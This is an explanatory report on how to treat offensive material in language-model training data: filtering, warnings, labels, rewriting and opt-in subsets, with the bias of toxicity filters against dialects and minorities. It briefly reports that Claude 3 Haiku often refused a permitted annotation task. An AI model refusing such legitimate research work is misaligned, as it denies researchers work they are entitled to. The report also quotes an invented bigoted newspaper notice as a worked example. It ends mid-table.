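# Filtering, warning labels and user choice: how to handle offensive material in language-model training data

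## Offensive text in training corpora and the choices it leaves

A language model is a computer program that writes by predicting, from the text so far, which word is likely to come next. It learns to do this from a *pretraining corpus*, a very large body of text, most of it from the web. Some of that text is racist, sexist, violent or otherwise offensive. Developers can delete the offensive text, keep it under a warning or a machine-readable label, rewrite it, leave it in and correct the model after training, or set it aside for people who ask for it. They disagree about which to do, partly because they disagree about how each choice affects a model and partly because they want different things from the model.

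Training corpora are too large for people to filter or label by hand. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open language model, describes a starting pool of 252.6 billion documents, mostly from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Rough automatic cleaning cut the pool to 38.7 billion.

### How a model takes on the manner of its corpus

Here is an invented notice in the style of a small-town American newspaper of the 1890s:

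> Forty Italians came in by Tuesday's train to lay pipe for the new reservoir. The Italian is by nature idle and quarrelsome, and householders will do well to bolt their doors.

Pretraining goes through such a text one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one). At each position the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The training program then looks up the token that really follows and computes a penalty, which is large if the model gave that token a low probability. For a document of $T$ tokens $w_1, \dots, w_T$ the total penalty, or loss, is

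$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable numbers. The program shifts those numbers slightly to make the loss smaller, then moves on to more text.

After "The Italian is by nature", the correct next word is "idle", because the newspaper printed it. A model that gave "idle" a probability of 1% gets a penalty of 4.6, and one that gave it 20% gets 1.6. The penalty doesn't depend on whether the sentence is true or fair. To predict old newspapers well, a model has to learn how they were written, including their prejudices.

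In an early experiment, *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) continued the pretraining of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 on web text that an automatic scorer had rated either toxic or non-toxic. Without a prompt, the original GPT-2 had a 33% chance of writing something toxic at least once in 25 attempts. Extra training on the toxic text raised this to 93%, and training on the non-toxic text lowered it to 9%. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026), the call for papers for a workshop on models that learn from at most 100 million words, describes small models that produced hate speech after training on a corpus meant to resemble what children hear and read. A later analysis found racist and sexualised text in that corpus, and the organisers have released a cleaned version.

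Pretraining produces a *base model*, which continues documents and does little else. It will continue a sermon from its opening, and if given the first sentence of the notice, it may well write something like the second. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, describe pretraining as teaching a model to simulate a wide range of characters. *Post-training*, the later stage that shapes the base model's behaviour, then draws out and refines one of these characters, the Assistant that people talk to in a chatbot. Developers do this with example conversations, among other methods, using far less text than in pretraining. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, pretrained a model on 500 billion tokens and post-trained it on about 145 million. They argue that values taught this late can end up as a thin overlay on habits the model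 already has. If they are right, the contents of the corpus matter even when post-training is careful.

### Toxicity is a measurement

The field's usual word for offensive language is *toxicity*, which in practice means whatever a given *toxicity classifier* scores as toxic. The classifier is a smaller model that takes a piece of text and returns a number, usually between 0 and 1. The best known is Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that use or study it. Jigsaw will shut the service down at the end of 2026. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment that is likely to drive someone out of a discussion. This definition suits the comment section of a news site but fits poorly with a newspaper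 whose readers died a century ago.

Jigsaw normalised the scores on a dataset that was half toxic and half not, and no real corpus looks like that. Hartmann and colleagues therefore reject two readings of the score. One, a popular reading that a user quotes on GitHub, is that a comment scoring 0.8 would strike eight readers in ten as toxic. The other, which Gehman and colleagues adopted, is that the score is the probability that a text is toxic. The balance of the dataset could matter a lot. Suppose that texts scoring 0.8 are toxic four times out of five in the half-and-half dataset, which means odds of 4 to 1. In a corpus where 4% of pages are toxic, the starting odds are 4 to 96 instead of even, and multiplying them by 4 gives 1 to 6. About one in seven pages scoring 0.8 would then be toxic, assuming that toxic and harmless pages each score as they did before.

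To act on a score, a developer has to pick a threshold, and a lower one catches more abuse but also more harmless text. Suppose the notice about the Italians scores 0.45. It would be non-toxic under the threshold of 0.5 that Gehman and colleagues used. Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, found that 0.4 worked best when they ran Perspective on web pages, and at that setting the notice would be toxic. *CuratorKIT* (2026), which describes a toolkit for preparing post-training data, uses two limits and a different classifier. The tool accepts anything below 0.1, rejects anything above 0.5 and can send the cases in between to a larger language model for a second check. The paper recommends raising the lower limit to 0.2 for clinical, legal or social-science text, which discusses sensitive subjects without being toxic and would otherwise send too many cases to the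 second check.

The same text can also be classified differently at the same threshold over time. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) used Perspective to rescore about 99,000 text snippets from 2020. The number scoring above 0.5 fell from 21,744 to 11,676. Jigsaw had retrained the classifier between the two scorings.

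Perspective also does not receive context. The remark about the idle and quarrelsome Italian could appear in a nativist pamphlet, a historian's chapter on nativism, a foolish character's dialogue in a novel, or an Italian American's angry reply. If the classifier gets only the sentence, it returns the same score each time. Slurs make this worse, because classifiers rely heavily on individual words. *Toxicity of the Commons* (Arnett, Jones and colleagues, 2024) found many uses of "bitch" in a set of historical newspapers, all referring to a dog or another animal. *ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) gives "child abuse is wrong, racism is wrong, sexism is wrong" as an example of a harmless statement that classifiers labelled toxic, while they failed to flag a remark about a group "bred" for sports and entertainment. The notice is like the second example, since it is thoroughly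 bigoted but contains no slur.

Two tests built on these tools are used often in the literature. In RealToxicityPrompts, a model continues some 100,000 sentence openings from the web, and Perspective scores what it writes. ToxiGen tests whether a classifier can tell veiled hostility from a mere mention of a minority. It contains 274,186 machine-written statements about 13 minority groups, half toxic and half benign, and nearly all free of slurs and swearing. Results on RealToxicityPrompts from different years are hard to compare because, as Pozzobon and colleagues found, Perspective's scores change as it is updated.

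In 2020 Gehman and colleagues reported that 4.3% of the documents in GPT-2's training corpus scored 0.5 or more for toxicity, against 2.1% in an open replica of it. OpenAI had already filtered GPT-2's corpus with a blocklist of offensive Reddit communities. In *What's in the Box?*, Luccioni and Viviano (2021) ran three hate-speech detectors over the same 5.8 million Common Crawl pages. The detectors flagged similar shares of the pages (4.02%, 5.24% and 6.38%) but picked out different kinds of page.

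The newer estimates from Mendu and colleagues separate *toxic* pages, which promote harm, from *topical* ones, which report or discuss it:

| Web corpus | Toxic pages | Toxic for hate or violence | Topical pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl (unfiltered) | 4.1% | 0.2% | 3.4% |
| C4 (filtered) | 2.1% | 0.3% | 6.8% |
| FineWeb (filtered) | 3.9% | 0.3% | 10.6% |

The overall toxicity rate is a poor guide to how much bigotry a corpus contains. In Common Crawl, sexual content makes up more than half of the toxic share, and only a few pages in a thousand promote hatred or violence. In FineWeb, pages that discuss harmful subjects outnumber pages that promote harm by almost three to one, and a crude classifier confuses the two. Mendu and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish them, but most of its false positives were pages that merely reported an incident of hate, violence or other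 harm.

### One notice, six treatments

Suppose now that a developer has the newspaper page with the forty Italians on it, and that the classifier has flagged it.

*Filtering* deletes the remark about the Italian character. Because filters mostly act on whole documents, they also delete the rest of the page, including the mentions of the forty men, the Tuesday train and the reservoir.

A *written warning* leaves every word of the notice in place and puts a passage of ordinary prose in front of it, perhaps like this:

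> The notice below, from the 1890s, presents idleness and bad temper as traits of Italians in general. This ethnic stereotype was common in the American press of the time and has no basis in fact.

The model then trains on both texts, predicting the words of the warning and then those of the notice. Arnett and colleagues proposed this for Common Corpus, a public-domain collection made up largely of 18th- and 19th-century books and newspapers. They had a language model write each warning in the language of the original and give cultural, ethical, legal or moral reasons. Minder and colleagues tried a related method in which the comment appears at a random point inside the document and is written in the first person, as the future assistant.

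A *label* adds one special symbol to the start of a document and changes nothing else. The developer puts a symbol meaning "unacceptable" before the notice and one meaning "acceptable" before harmless documents. After training, someone places the "acceptable" symbol before a request so that the model continues in the style of the documents that had it. This method is called *conditional training*, and Gehman and colleagues tested an early version on GPT-2.

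*Rewriting* hands the notice to another model, which might return:

> Forty Italian labourers arrived on Tuesday's train to lay pipe for the new reservoir. Some householders shared a common prejudice of the day and were wary of them.

This version keeps the facts about the pipe-laying and reports that prejudice existed. It omits the sentence that expressed the prejudice, and the model is never trained on the newspaper's own wording.

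A single corpus can combine these treatments. Arnett and colleagues score each text from 0 to 3 on five kinds of offence: race or origin, gender and sexuality, religion, disability, and violence. They rewrite texts that total 7 or more, add a warning to those that total 4 to 6 or score 3 in a single category, and leave milder texts unchanged. The notice would probably score 2 for origin, which indicates clear bias without much aggression, and 0 elsewhere, so it would stay unchanged. A stricter reader might give it a 3, in which case it would carry a warning. Neither score would lead to rewriting, because a text must offend in at least three categories to total 7.

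A developer can also *keep the notice unmarked and correct the model later*. The notice then enters training as the newspaper printed it. Post-training has to deal with whatever the model learns from it, for example through conversations in which the assistant declines to generalise about Italians.

The last arrangement is *opt-in*, which can apply to the data or to the finished model. *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026), on a Hindi language model, describes opt-in data. The model's developers moved 498,892 highly toxic documents, out of 83.6 million, into a separate subset that other researchers can download for work on toxicity. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) describes the same arrangement for Portuguese. The notice would be in the toxic subset, so it would be left out when a model is trained on the main one. With an opt-in model, the notice may well be in the corpus, but the product shows such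 text only to users who ask for it.

### Three aims

Much of the disagreement over these treatments comes from people having different aims. One aim is a model that does not produce offensive text. Such a model would not call anyone idle by nature when asked about Italian immigration. RealToxicityPrompts roughly measures this.

Another aim is a model that *understands offence*. It could explain what is wrong with the notice, recognise the same idea in modern language, and distinguish the historian's quotation from the pamphlet. A model that never touches the subject can do well on the first aim and badly on this one. The two aims can even conflict. Hartvigsen and colleagues needed a model that could produce offence to make others better at recognising it. They built ToxiGen by prompting GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, to write subtly hateful statements, and classifiers trained on the results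 got 7 to 19% better at spotting veiled hatred in text written by humans.

The remaining aim is a *faithful record* of what people wrote. Arnett and colleagues want safer models, but they consider over-correcting a historical corpus almost as damaging as under-correcting it. A historian who wants to know how 1890s newspapers wrote about immigrants needs the sentence about bolting the doors, in the original words. A model that could supply it on request, in the right voice, would serve that historian well, but Perspective might rate its output as toxic.

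## Removing offensive text: how filters work, what they achieve and whose writing they take out

People who favour removal argue that a model imitates its training text, so the most direct way to stop it from producing bigoted writing is to leave such writing out of the corpus. Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021) make a similar argument in *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*. They cite a comparison by Gehman and colleagues in which models trained only on Wikipedia wrote less toxic text than models trained on other web text, which suggests that the toxicity comes from the corpus.

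Post-training may come too late to fix the problem. If Minder and colleagues are right that values taught late can end up as a thin overlay, a model that has learned to write the notice about the Italians can still write it, and an unusual prompt or a little more training may bring the habit back. The risk is much smaller for a model that never learned to write this way.

The case for removing offensive text is stronger for open-weight models, whose developers publish the model's adjustable numbers, or weights, for anyone to download. A company that runs a chatbot on its own computers can use a second program to catch offensive replies before they reach the user. Someone who downloads the weights can leave that program out, or train the model to stop refusing requests. Filtering doesn't make misuse impossible, because they could also train the model on offensive text of their own, but they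 would have to collect the text and pay for the training.

### Web addresses, word lists and classifiers

The kind of filter that needs the least computing, almost none, uses only the web address. The developer looks up the domain (the part of the address that names the site) in a list of sites known for pornography, hate or other unwanted material, and drops every page from a listed site. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025), which surveys 55 technical reports on language models, gives RefinedWeb, the corpus behind the open model Falcon, as its example of this method. The filter keeps or drops a whole site at once. A public library's newspaper archive is unlikely to be on such a list, so the 1890s notice would stay in the corpus, and so would the abuse in a respectable newspaper's comment section.

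A word-list filter checks the text itself. The best-known case is C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, which Google researchers built from the Common Crawl snapshot of April 2019. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) reports that the cleaning program keeps only lines that end in a punctuation mark and have at least three words. It discards pages with fewer than five sentences, pages of placeholder text, and pages that a language detector rates less than 99% likely to be in English. It also discards every page that contains any entry from the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". That list was first made to keep a search engine from suggesting rude completions, and it includes the word "sex" as well as slurs.

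A single match removes the whole page, so long pages are more likely to be removed. Based on the sizes Dodge and colleagues give, the list removed about 30 million of 395 million pages (8%), but 42 billion of 198 billion tokens (21%). The average removed page had about 1,400 tokens, more than three times as many as the average page that stayed. A novel or a court judgment has far more chances to include a listed word than a two-line insult does. The notice about the Italians would stay because it contains no listed word.

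A classifier takes more work to build than a word list. People label many thousands of comments as toxic or acceptable, and a small model is trained to predict those labels. The developer then drops every document that scores above a chosen threshold. According to Stranisci and Hardmeier, the developers of Google's Gemini and DeepMind's earlier model Gopher used a classifier called Perspective API. The open corpus Dolma came with a fastText classifier, a very fast type that relies mostly on words and short runs of words. Unlike a word list, a classifier can give a low score to a medical page that mentions sex, but it can also learn its labellers' mistakes.

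Developers often combine these methods. According to *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023), they usually remove badly written pages first, then duplicates, then toxic text.

### Filtering by what a document makes likely

Ngo and colleagues at the AI company Cohere wanted a filter that could detect hostile ideas expressed in polite words. Their method uses the predictions of a language model trained on the unfiltered corpus.

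They began by training a model with 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on 366 gigabytes of web text. They then wrote *trigger phrases*, short statements of the rhetoric they wanted to remove. One was "Social justice warriors hate the white race." The program takes the opening of a document, appends a trigger phrase, and asks the model how probable the phrase is as a continuation. After a recipe for soup the phrase is wildly improbable. After a white-nationalist essay it is much less so. For a document $d$ and trigger phrases $t_1, \dots, t_K$, the score is

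$$s(d) = \max_{k} \log p(t_k \mid d)$$

and the program removes the document if the score is above a threshold, which Ngo and colleagues set at −4.0. Together with a word list, which they ran first, this left a corpus 3.7% smaller than the original.

This method would probably catch the notice about the Italians, which contains nothing for a word list to match, because a trigger phrase such as "immigrants are lazy and dangerous" would follow naturally from it. But the phrase might also follow from a historian's chapter that quotes the notice, so the method could flag that too. The program also reads only the top of each document. If the newspaper page opened with grain prices, the notice further down would not affect the score.

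Eleven Cohere employees read samples of the documents that the method marked for removal and for keeping. Of those marked for removal, 9.4% were harmful, 5.9% discussed or opposed harmful views, and 83% were harmless. Of those marked for keeping, 0.7% were harmful. Harmful text was therefore 14 times as common in the documents marked for removal, but fewer than one in ten of those documents deserved to be removed.

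Models with 355 million parameters wrote less toxic text after training on Ngo and colleagues' filtered corpus than after training on unfiltered text or on text filtered by a word list alone. They also did a little worse than the unfiltered model on standard tests of prediction. The researchers suspected that the tests were partly to blame, because 2.3% of the examples in one of them contained words from the list. But in a follow-up with two smaller models, one trained on unfiltered text and one on text filtered by the word list, the filtered model was slightly worse at ordinary text too. When asked to guess the last word of a passage, the unfiltered model got 49.0% right and the filtered one 46.2%. After the researchers took the offending passages out of the test, the scores were 48.9% and 46.2%.

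The method also needs a fairly large model to do the scoring, because models with 128 million and 355 million parameters did not reliably find the right documents. Trigger phrases about politics worked better than ones about sexism or homophobia. Anyone can choose their own phrases, and Ngo and colleagues warn that a malicious developer could use the same program to remove criticism of its own views.

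### What stricter filtering buys and what it costs

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind tested classifier filtering more fully. They trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on C4, text that the word list had already filtered. They scored every document with Perspective and trained three more models of the same size, leaving out documents that scored above 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 respectively. All four models trained for the same number of steps, so those with less text repeated it more often.

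The last three columns show results on RealToxicityPrompts. Each percentage is the chance that at least one of 25 continuations of a prompt scored above 0.5 for toxicity.

| Highest score allowed in the corpus | Documents kept | No prompt | Harmless prompt | Toxic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100% | 16% | 44% | 87% |
| 0.2 | 85% | 9% | 28% | 63% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 11% | 20% | 56% |
| 0.05 | 22% | 4% | 17% | 41% |

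Filtering clearly works on this measure, but it also removes many documents that wouldn't usually be called toxic. Only 0.6% of C4's documents scored 0.5 or more, the usual threshold for calling a text toxic. Even the mildest filter removed 15% of the documents, or 25 for every one that reached that threshold. The strictest removed 78%, and the resulting model still wrote something toxic for 41% of the toxic prompts. Much of the tone in those cases probably comes from the prompt.

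The researchers also left the corpus unfiltered and checked the model's output instead. For each prompt, the model wrote up to four continuations, and a separate classifier picked the first acceptable one, or the least toxic if none passed. This brought the three rates down to 1%, 5% and 31%, all lower than with the strictest corpus filter, without removing any training text. Combining the two methods gave 1%, 1% and 8%. So a company that controls its own product can get more from checking outputs than from filtering the corpus. The case for removal is stronger for open-weight models, where users can switch such checks off. Welbl and colleagues tested base models, so it is also uncertain how much of the improvement would remain after post-training.

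Human raters also found the filtered models less toxic, but their judgements of individual outputs matched Perspective's scores much less closely. After strong filtering, they judged most of the outputs that Perspective scored above 0.75 to be false alarms. Of the most strictly filtered model's outputs that scored above 0.5, 30% contained the word "gay". A developer who kept tightening the filter to lower the score further might mostly be teaching the model to avoid that word.

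Measured by loss, the penalty for poor predictions, the strictest filter left the 1.4-billion-parameter model about as good at predicting C4 as a model less than a third of its size (417 million parameters) trained on unfiltered text. On a test of guessing a passage's last word, accuracy fell from 50.1% to 34.9%. Part of this decline must come from having so much less text to learn from, and a developer with a larger supply could avoid some of it.

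The damage was greatest on toxic text. Loss per token rose by 0.17 on documents that Perspective scored below 0.1, and by 0.9 on documents scoring 0.5 or more. Since the loss is a logarithm, a rise of 0.17 means that the model typically gives the correct next token about a sixth less probability than before ($e^{-0.17} \approx 0.84$). A rise of 0.9 cuts that probability to about two-fifths of what it was ($e^{-0.9} \approx 0.41$). A supporter of removal would call this a success, because the aim was to make the model bad at predicting toxic text.

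Removing offensive text matters more to someone who wants a model that understands offence. Welbl and colleagues trained one simple toxicity detector on the internal activity of the unfiltered model and another on that of the most strictly filtered model. The F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, fell from 0.78 to 0.73, a modest drop given that the filter had removed nearly four-fifths of the training documents. Raters also saw almost no change in how grammatical or comprehensible the model's writing was.

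Filtering also hurt predictions more for some groups than for others. The unfiltered model predicted Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412, but filtering raised the loss more for the women. Among ethnic groups, sentences about Hispanic Americans were the easiest for the unfiltered model to predict, and filtering raised their loss the most. Tweets in African American English were already harder to predict than tweets in white-aligned English (5.53 against 4.77), and filtering widened the gap.

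Welbl and colleagues warn that such gaps can understate the problem. Their proof concerns checks on a model's output. If a check accepts a given text with probability at least $\varepsilon$, it can raise the loss per token on that text by no more than

$$\Delta L \le -\frac{\ln \varepsilon}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens. Suppose that a check rejects 99 out of 100 attempts to write about female actors. For a passage of 100 tokens the loss rises by at most 4.6 divided by 100, or 0.046, which is easy to overlook. Users would nonetheless hardly ever see anything about female actors. A large gap in loss is therefore good evidence of bias, while a small one is weak evidence of fairness.

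### Whom the C4 word list removed

To find out what the bad-words list had taken out of C4, Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Other groups were about science, medicine and health, or about law and politics.

They also checked 22 kinds of identity term and found that pages with words for sexual orientation, such as "lesbian", "gay" and "heterosexual", were the most likely to be missing. In a sample of 50 removed pages, 22% of those that mentioned "lesbian" and 36% of those that mentioned "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Most of the others were presumably pages the list was meant to remove. But the harmless ones included pages about same-sex marriage and dating, so a model trained on C4 had less to learn from on those subjects.

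The best-known finding is that the word list removed some dialects of English much more often than others. A statistical tool, built from 60 million tweets and US census data, estimated which variety of English each page was in. The list had removed 42% of the pages classed as African American English and 32% of those classed as Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those classed as white-aligned English. Of the pages in the finished corpus, 97.8% were classed as white-aligned and 0.07% as African American. Dodge and colleagues recommend against using word lists to filter web corpora.

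The 42% figure partly reflects how the word list treats pages about rap. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, asked three native speakers of African American English with training in linguistics to read pages that the same tool had picked out of C4. The readers found features of the dialect in 45% of the texts to which the tool had given a 50% to 60% probability of containing it, but in only 23% of those it had rated above 90%. Many of the pages were lists of search terms or of rappers' names.

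The direction of the finding still seems right. Deas and colleagues also ran a different detector, which looks for grammar such as the missing verb in "he at home", and found that the word list lowered the frequency of every feature the detector covers. But the list can't be the main reason C4 has so little African American English. The tool's estimate of the share was already only 0.11% of pages before the list was used, and it was 0.07% afterwards. Most of the shortage comes from which texts Common Crawl contains and from the other cleaning steps.

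Classifiers raise a similar problem in a different way. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tested four ways of making GPT-2 less toxic. The first gives the pretrained model extra training on comments that people had labelled non-toxic, two steer the model as it generates text, and the last picks the least toxic of ten outputs. None of these methods filters a pretraining corpus, though the first comes close.

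All four reduced toxicity. The researchers measured the side effects on harmless tweets with *perplexity*, which is $e$ raised to the power of the loss and is higher when the model predicts worse. One steering method multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on white-aligned English and by 4.3 on tweets that mention minorities. With the other, stronger steering widened the gap between dialects. Perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on white-aligned English before steering, and almost 400 times as high at the strongest setting. When human raters compared continuations, they judged those written in response to African American English worse on every measure of quality, and the models tended to change the subject.

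Xu and colleagues trace this to the labels. Crowdworkers who don't know African American English often mistake it for abuse. Because so many toxic comments attack minorities, words like "gay" and "Muslim" appear mostly in comments labelled toxic, and a classifier learns to treat the words themselves as signs of toxicity. If they are right, any method that depends on those labels, including corpus filtering, should have the same fault. The results of Welbl and colleagues fit that prediction.

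Several studies have confirmed the labelling problem. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews work in which classifiers were up to twice as likely to call tweets in African American English offensive. It also describes a study in which annotators with more racist views were less likely to flag anti-Black remarks and more likely to mark African American English as toxic. In another of its examples, a toxicity-scoring service rated many American drag queens' Twitter accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists.

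### Whether better classifiers solve the problem

This evidence doesn't show that filtering must be unfair. Much of it comes from a crude word list and from tools dating from 2021 or earlier, and Welbl and colleagues suggest that less biased classifiers could ease the trade-off.

Stranisci and Hardmeier provide the best support for that reply. They took five samples of Common Crawl, each with about 128,000 mentions of people they could identify in the Wikidata database, and counted how many mentions each filter would remove. They grouped the people by gender and by whether their origins were Western or post-colonial. The post-colonial group includes minorities such as African Americans.

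| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 word list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| fastText classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check classifier | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |
| Perspective API | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |

Every classifier removed far less than the word list, and Perspective treated the four groups almost alike. Both results are what we would expect if the reply is right. But the other two classifiers were three to four times as likely to remove a mention of a Western woman as of a Western man, a wider gap than the word list's. Those two are also the kind a developer can run cheaply over billions of pages, and Perspective is about to shut down. The comparison covers only people prominent enough for a Wikidata entry, so it is little evidence of how a classifier treats what ordinary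 people write.

The newer evidence on dialect is less encouraging. Deas and colleagues ran 16 automatic filters, including toxicity classifiers, on web pages in African American and white mainstream English. Thirteen gave the pages in African American English scores that made removal more likely. The researchers chose these pages with a tool their own annotators had found unreliable, so the result may again reflect rap lyrics and lists of names as much as dialect. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) tested toxic-bert, a widely used open classifier. It scored African American English as 1.8 times as toxic as standard American English on average, and its scores for "identity hate" were 8.8 times as high.

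A larger audit compares old and new tools directly. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, collected 72,659 sentences from Common Crawl that at least one of four corpus filters had flagged. The C4 word list flagged 76.8% of those that mentioned transgender people, against 48.5% for cisgender people. It also flagged 99.3% of those that mentioned Central Americans. On the same Central American sentences the classifier from Dolma flagged 8.1%, and HateBERT, a classifier that learned from banned Reddit communities, flagged 0.4%. (These percentages are shares of sentences that some filter had already flagged. They don't mean that the list would delete nearly everything about Central America.)

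The researchers then gave the sentences to three much larger classifiers, each with about 8 billion parameters, which companies use to check chatbot inputs and outputs. Despite their size and modern training, all three flagged mentions of transgender people about one and a half to nearly two times as often as mentions of cisgender people. Two of them also matched the C4 word list fairly closely in what they flagged.

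Some of that gap could reflect a real difference in content. Sexual pages may mention transgender people more often than other pages do, and a filter against sexual content would then be right to flag more text that mentions them. But two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged, which suggests that this is not the whole explanation. Two readers are very few, however, and the true share of false alarms is probably lower, because the researchers deliberately picked many sentences on which the systems disagreed.

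A good classifier therefore removes much less text than a word list does and is more likely to keep harmless pages about medicine or marriage. Most of the classifiers tested since 2025, including the newest and largest, still treat some groups worse than others.

Other filters may matter more for minority writing than toxicity filters do. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's samples, filters that keep only pages resembling good writing removed between 11% and 45% of the mentions, many times more than any toxicity filter. They removed a larger share of the mentions of men than of women. FineWeb-Edu is a version of the FineWeb corpus restricted to pages that a classifier rates as educational. Deas and colleagues estimate that African American English makes up about 0.03% of FineWeb's documents and 0.0009% of FineWeb-Edu's. A developer who did no toxicity filtering could therefore still lose nearly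 all of the dialect by keeping only educational pages.

### What developers filter now

It is hard to know what most developers remove, because many don't disclose it. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed models from 2024 and earlier and found that the reports on GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2 did not mention filtering the corpus for harmful content. Google said in its Gemini report that it filtered according to its own policies, and in its report on the smaller Gemma it mentioned both simple rules and classifiers without naming them. Earlier developers were more open. The developers of C4 published the scripts for recreating it, and Dodge and colleagues later released downloadable copies made with and without the word list.

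A recent example is Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters. According to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), the company filtered "not safe for work" content out of the corpus, removed or redacted personal data, and deleted duplicates so that the model would memorise less. It plans to add detectors for individual harms.

The report's introduction describes this as filtering out harmful content, but "not safe for work" usually means pornography and other sexual or graphic material, and the section on safety filtering does not define the term. A racist essay in sober prose might well pass the filter, as might the notice about the Italians. The section also gives no threshold, share of text removed or error rate. An appendix lists signals that Reflection computed for web pages, including a count of blocked words and the site's category in a public list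 of web domains. These signals could be used to build a word-list filter and an address filter, but the safety section does not mention using them to remove any text.

Reflection does report figures of this kind for other filters. For the program that discards blank scanned pages, it gives the share of correct removals (98.2%) and the share of good pages lost by mistake (0.06%). It also reports that, after it had removed duplicates, text-quality rules and further classifiers cut its English web text from 47 trillion tokens to 6.7 trillion. Such figures can be published for offensive text too, since the team behind the Hindi corpus with the separate toxic subset says exactly how many documents it moved.

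Reflection ran an audit of technical writing much like the one Dodge and colleagues ran on C4. It applied standard quality rules to its collections of web pages on mathematics, code and science, and found that they would have removed 80 to 88% of the text, so it wrote separate rules for each subject. A developer could run a similar check on pages about same-sex marriage or sexual health with the tools already in use, but a check for dialects would need a better detector than the one built from tweets.

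## Keeping offensive text under a written warning: the proposal for historical corpora

Filtering is hardest to justify for old books and newspapers. A developer who deletes a modern web page can usually find a similar one, but the supply of newspapers from the 1890s is fixed. In *Toxicity of the Commons*, Arnett and colleagues proposed keeping most offensive historical passages and putting a written warning in front of the worse ones. They did the work at Pleias, the Paris company that built Common Corpus.

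Historical text is a large part of Common Corpus. Of the corpus's roughly 2 trillion tokens, 886 billion (44%) come from Open Culture, a collection of public-domain books and newspapers (Langlais, Rosas Hinostroza and colleagues, 2025). The whole corpus is small next to the 14 to 36 trillion tokens that the paper gives for models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen 3. A developer who uses only public-domain and openly licensed text therefore has little text to spare.

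Existing classifiers would also have removed the wrong texts. Arnett and colleagues tried an open toxicity classifier, built for modern web text, on samples from the corpus. It gave a score of 0.99 out of 1 to a newspaper report of a man who cut his mother's throat, and the same score to a passage of biblical dietary law. A French text about the inscription on a church bell got 0.97. The researchers suspect that archaic language, capital letters and scanning errors cause such classifiers to make mistakes, so they built their own.

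### Scoring two million passages

Annotators first scored a few passages from 0 to 3 for each kind of offence. A 0 means the text mentions stereotypes or violence only objectively, if at all, and a 1 means it implies a bias. A 2 means it states the bias clearly but without much aggression. A 3 means it promotes hatred or the superiority of one group, calls for violence, or argues persuasively for a stereotype. The annotators disregarded slurs so that the scores would reflect the ideas in a passage, whereas C4's filter checks only for listed words.

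Arnett and colleagues used these scores to choose a language model and refine its instructions. GPT-3.5 tended to score too low, while Claude 3 Haiku scored too high and often refused the task. Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta, came closest to the human scores. They then used it to score 2 million passages from 13 collections in nine languages, and released the results as a public dataset called ToxicCommons.

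There is very little human annotation. The researchers report 15 annotated passages, though their appendix prints 17, all from American newspapers. Nobody checked Llama's scores in the other eight languages against human scores. Three of the printed annotations mistakenly attribute the score to the word "Chinaman", which does not occur in those passages. A report of a shop brawl involving four Native American men has a human score of 0 for origin in one appendix and 2 in another. Llama gave the same report 3 for race, 3 for origin and 2 for violence.

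Some of the offensive passages in ToxicCommons are not historical. One of the examples from the American newspapers describes a terrorist who was "radicalized online" and recruits on social media, although Langlais and colleagues date that collection to between 1690 and 1963. Another, a lurid oath attributed to the Jesuits, is interrupted by a chatbot's refusal, "I can't fulfill that request." The model that Pleias used to repair scanning errors most likely made up this text. It is built on Llama 3, and Langlais and colleagues acknowledge that it can end up rewriting badly damaged text.

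Running Llama over the whole corpus would have taken a lot of compute, so Arnett and colleagues trained Celadon, a classifier with about 140 million parameters, to predict Llama's scores. On the same hardware, Llama took 205 minutes to process 100,000 passages and Celadon took 5.

Plain accuracy says little about how good Celadon is, because most passages score 0. For disability it was right 98.5% of the time, but a program that always answered 0 would have been right about 98% of the time. The researchers therefore also report a weighted accuracy. Their published counts show that this is the average of four success rates, one for each of Llama's scores from 0 to 3. The last two columns of this table, calculated from the same counts, show what Celadon did with the passages that Llama had given a 3:

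| Kind of offence | Weighted accuracy | Celadon also gave 3 | Celadon gave 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
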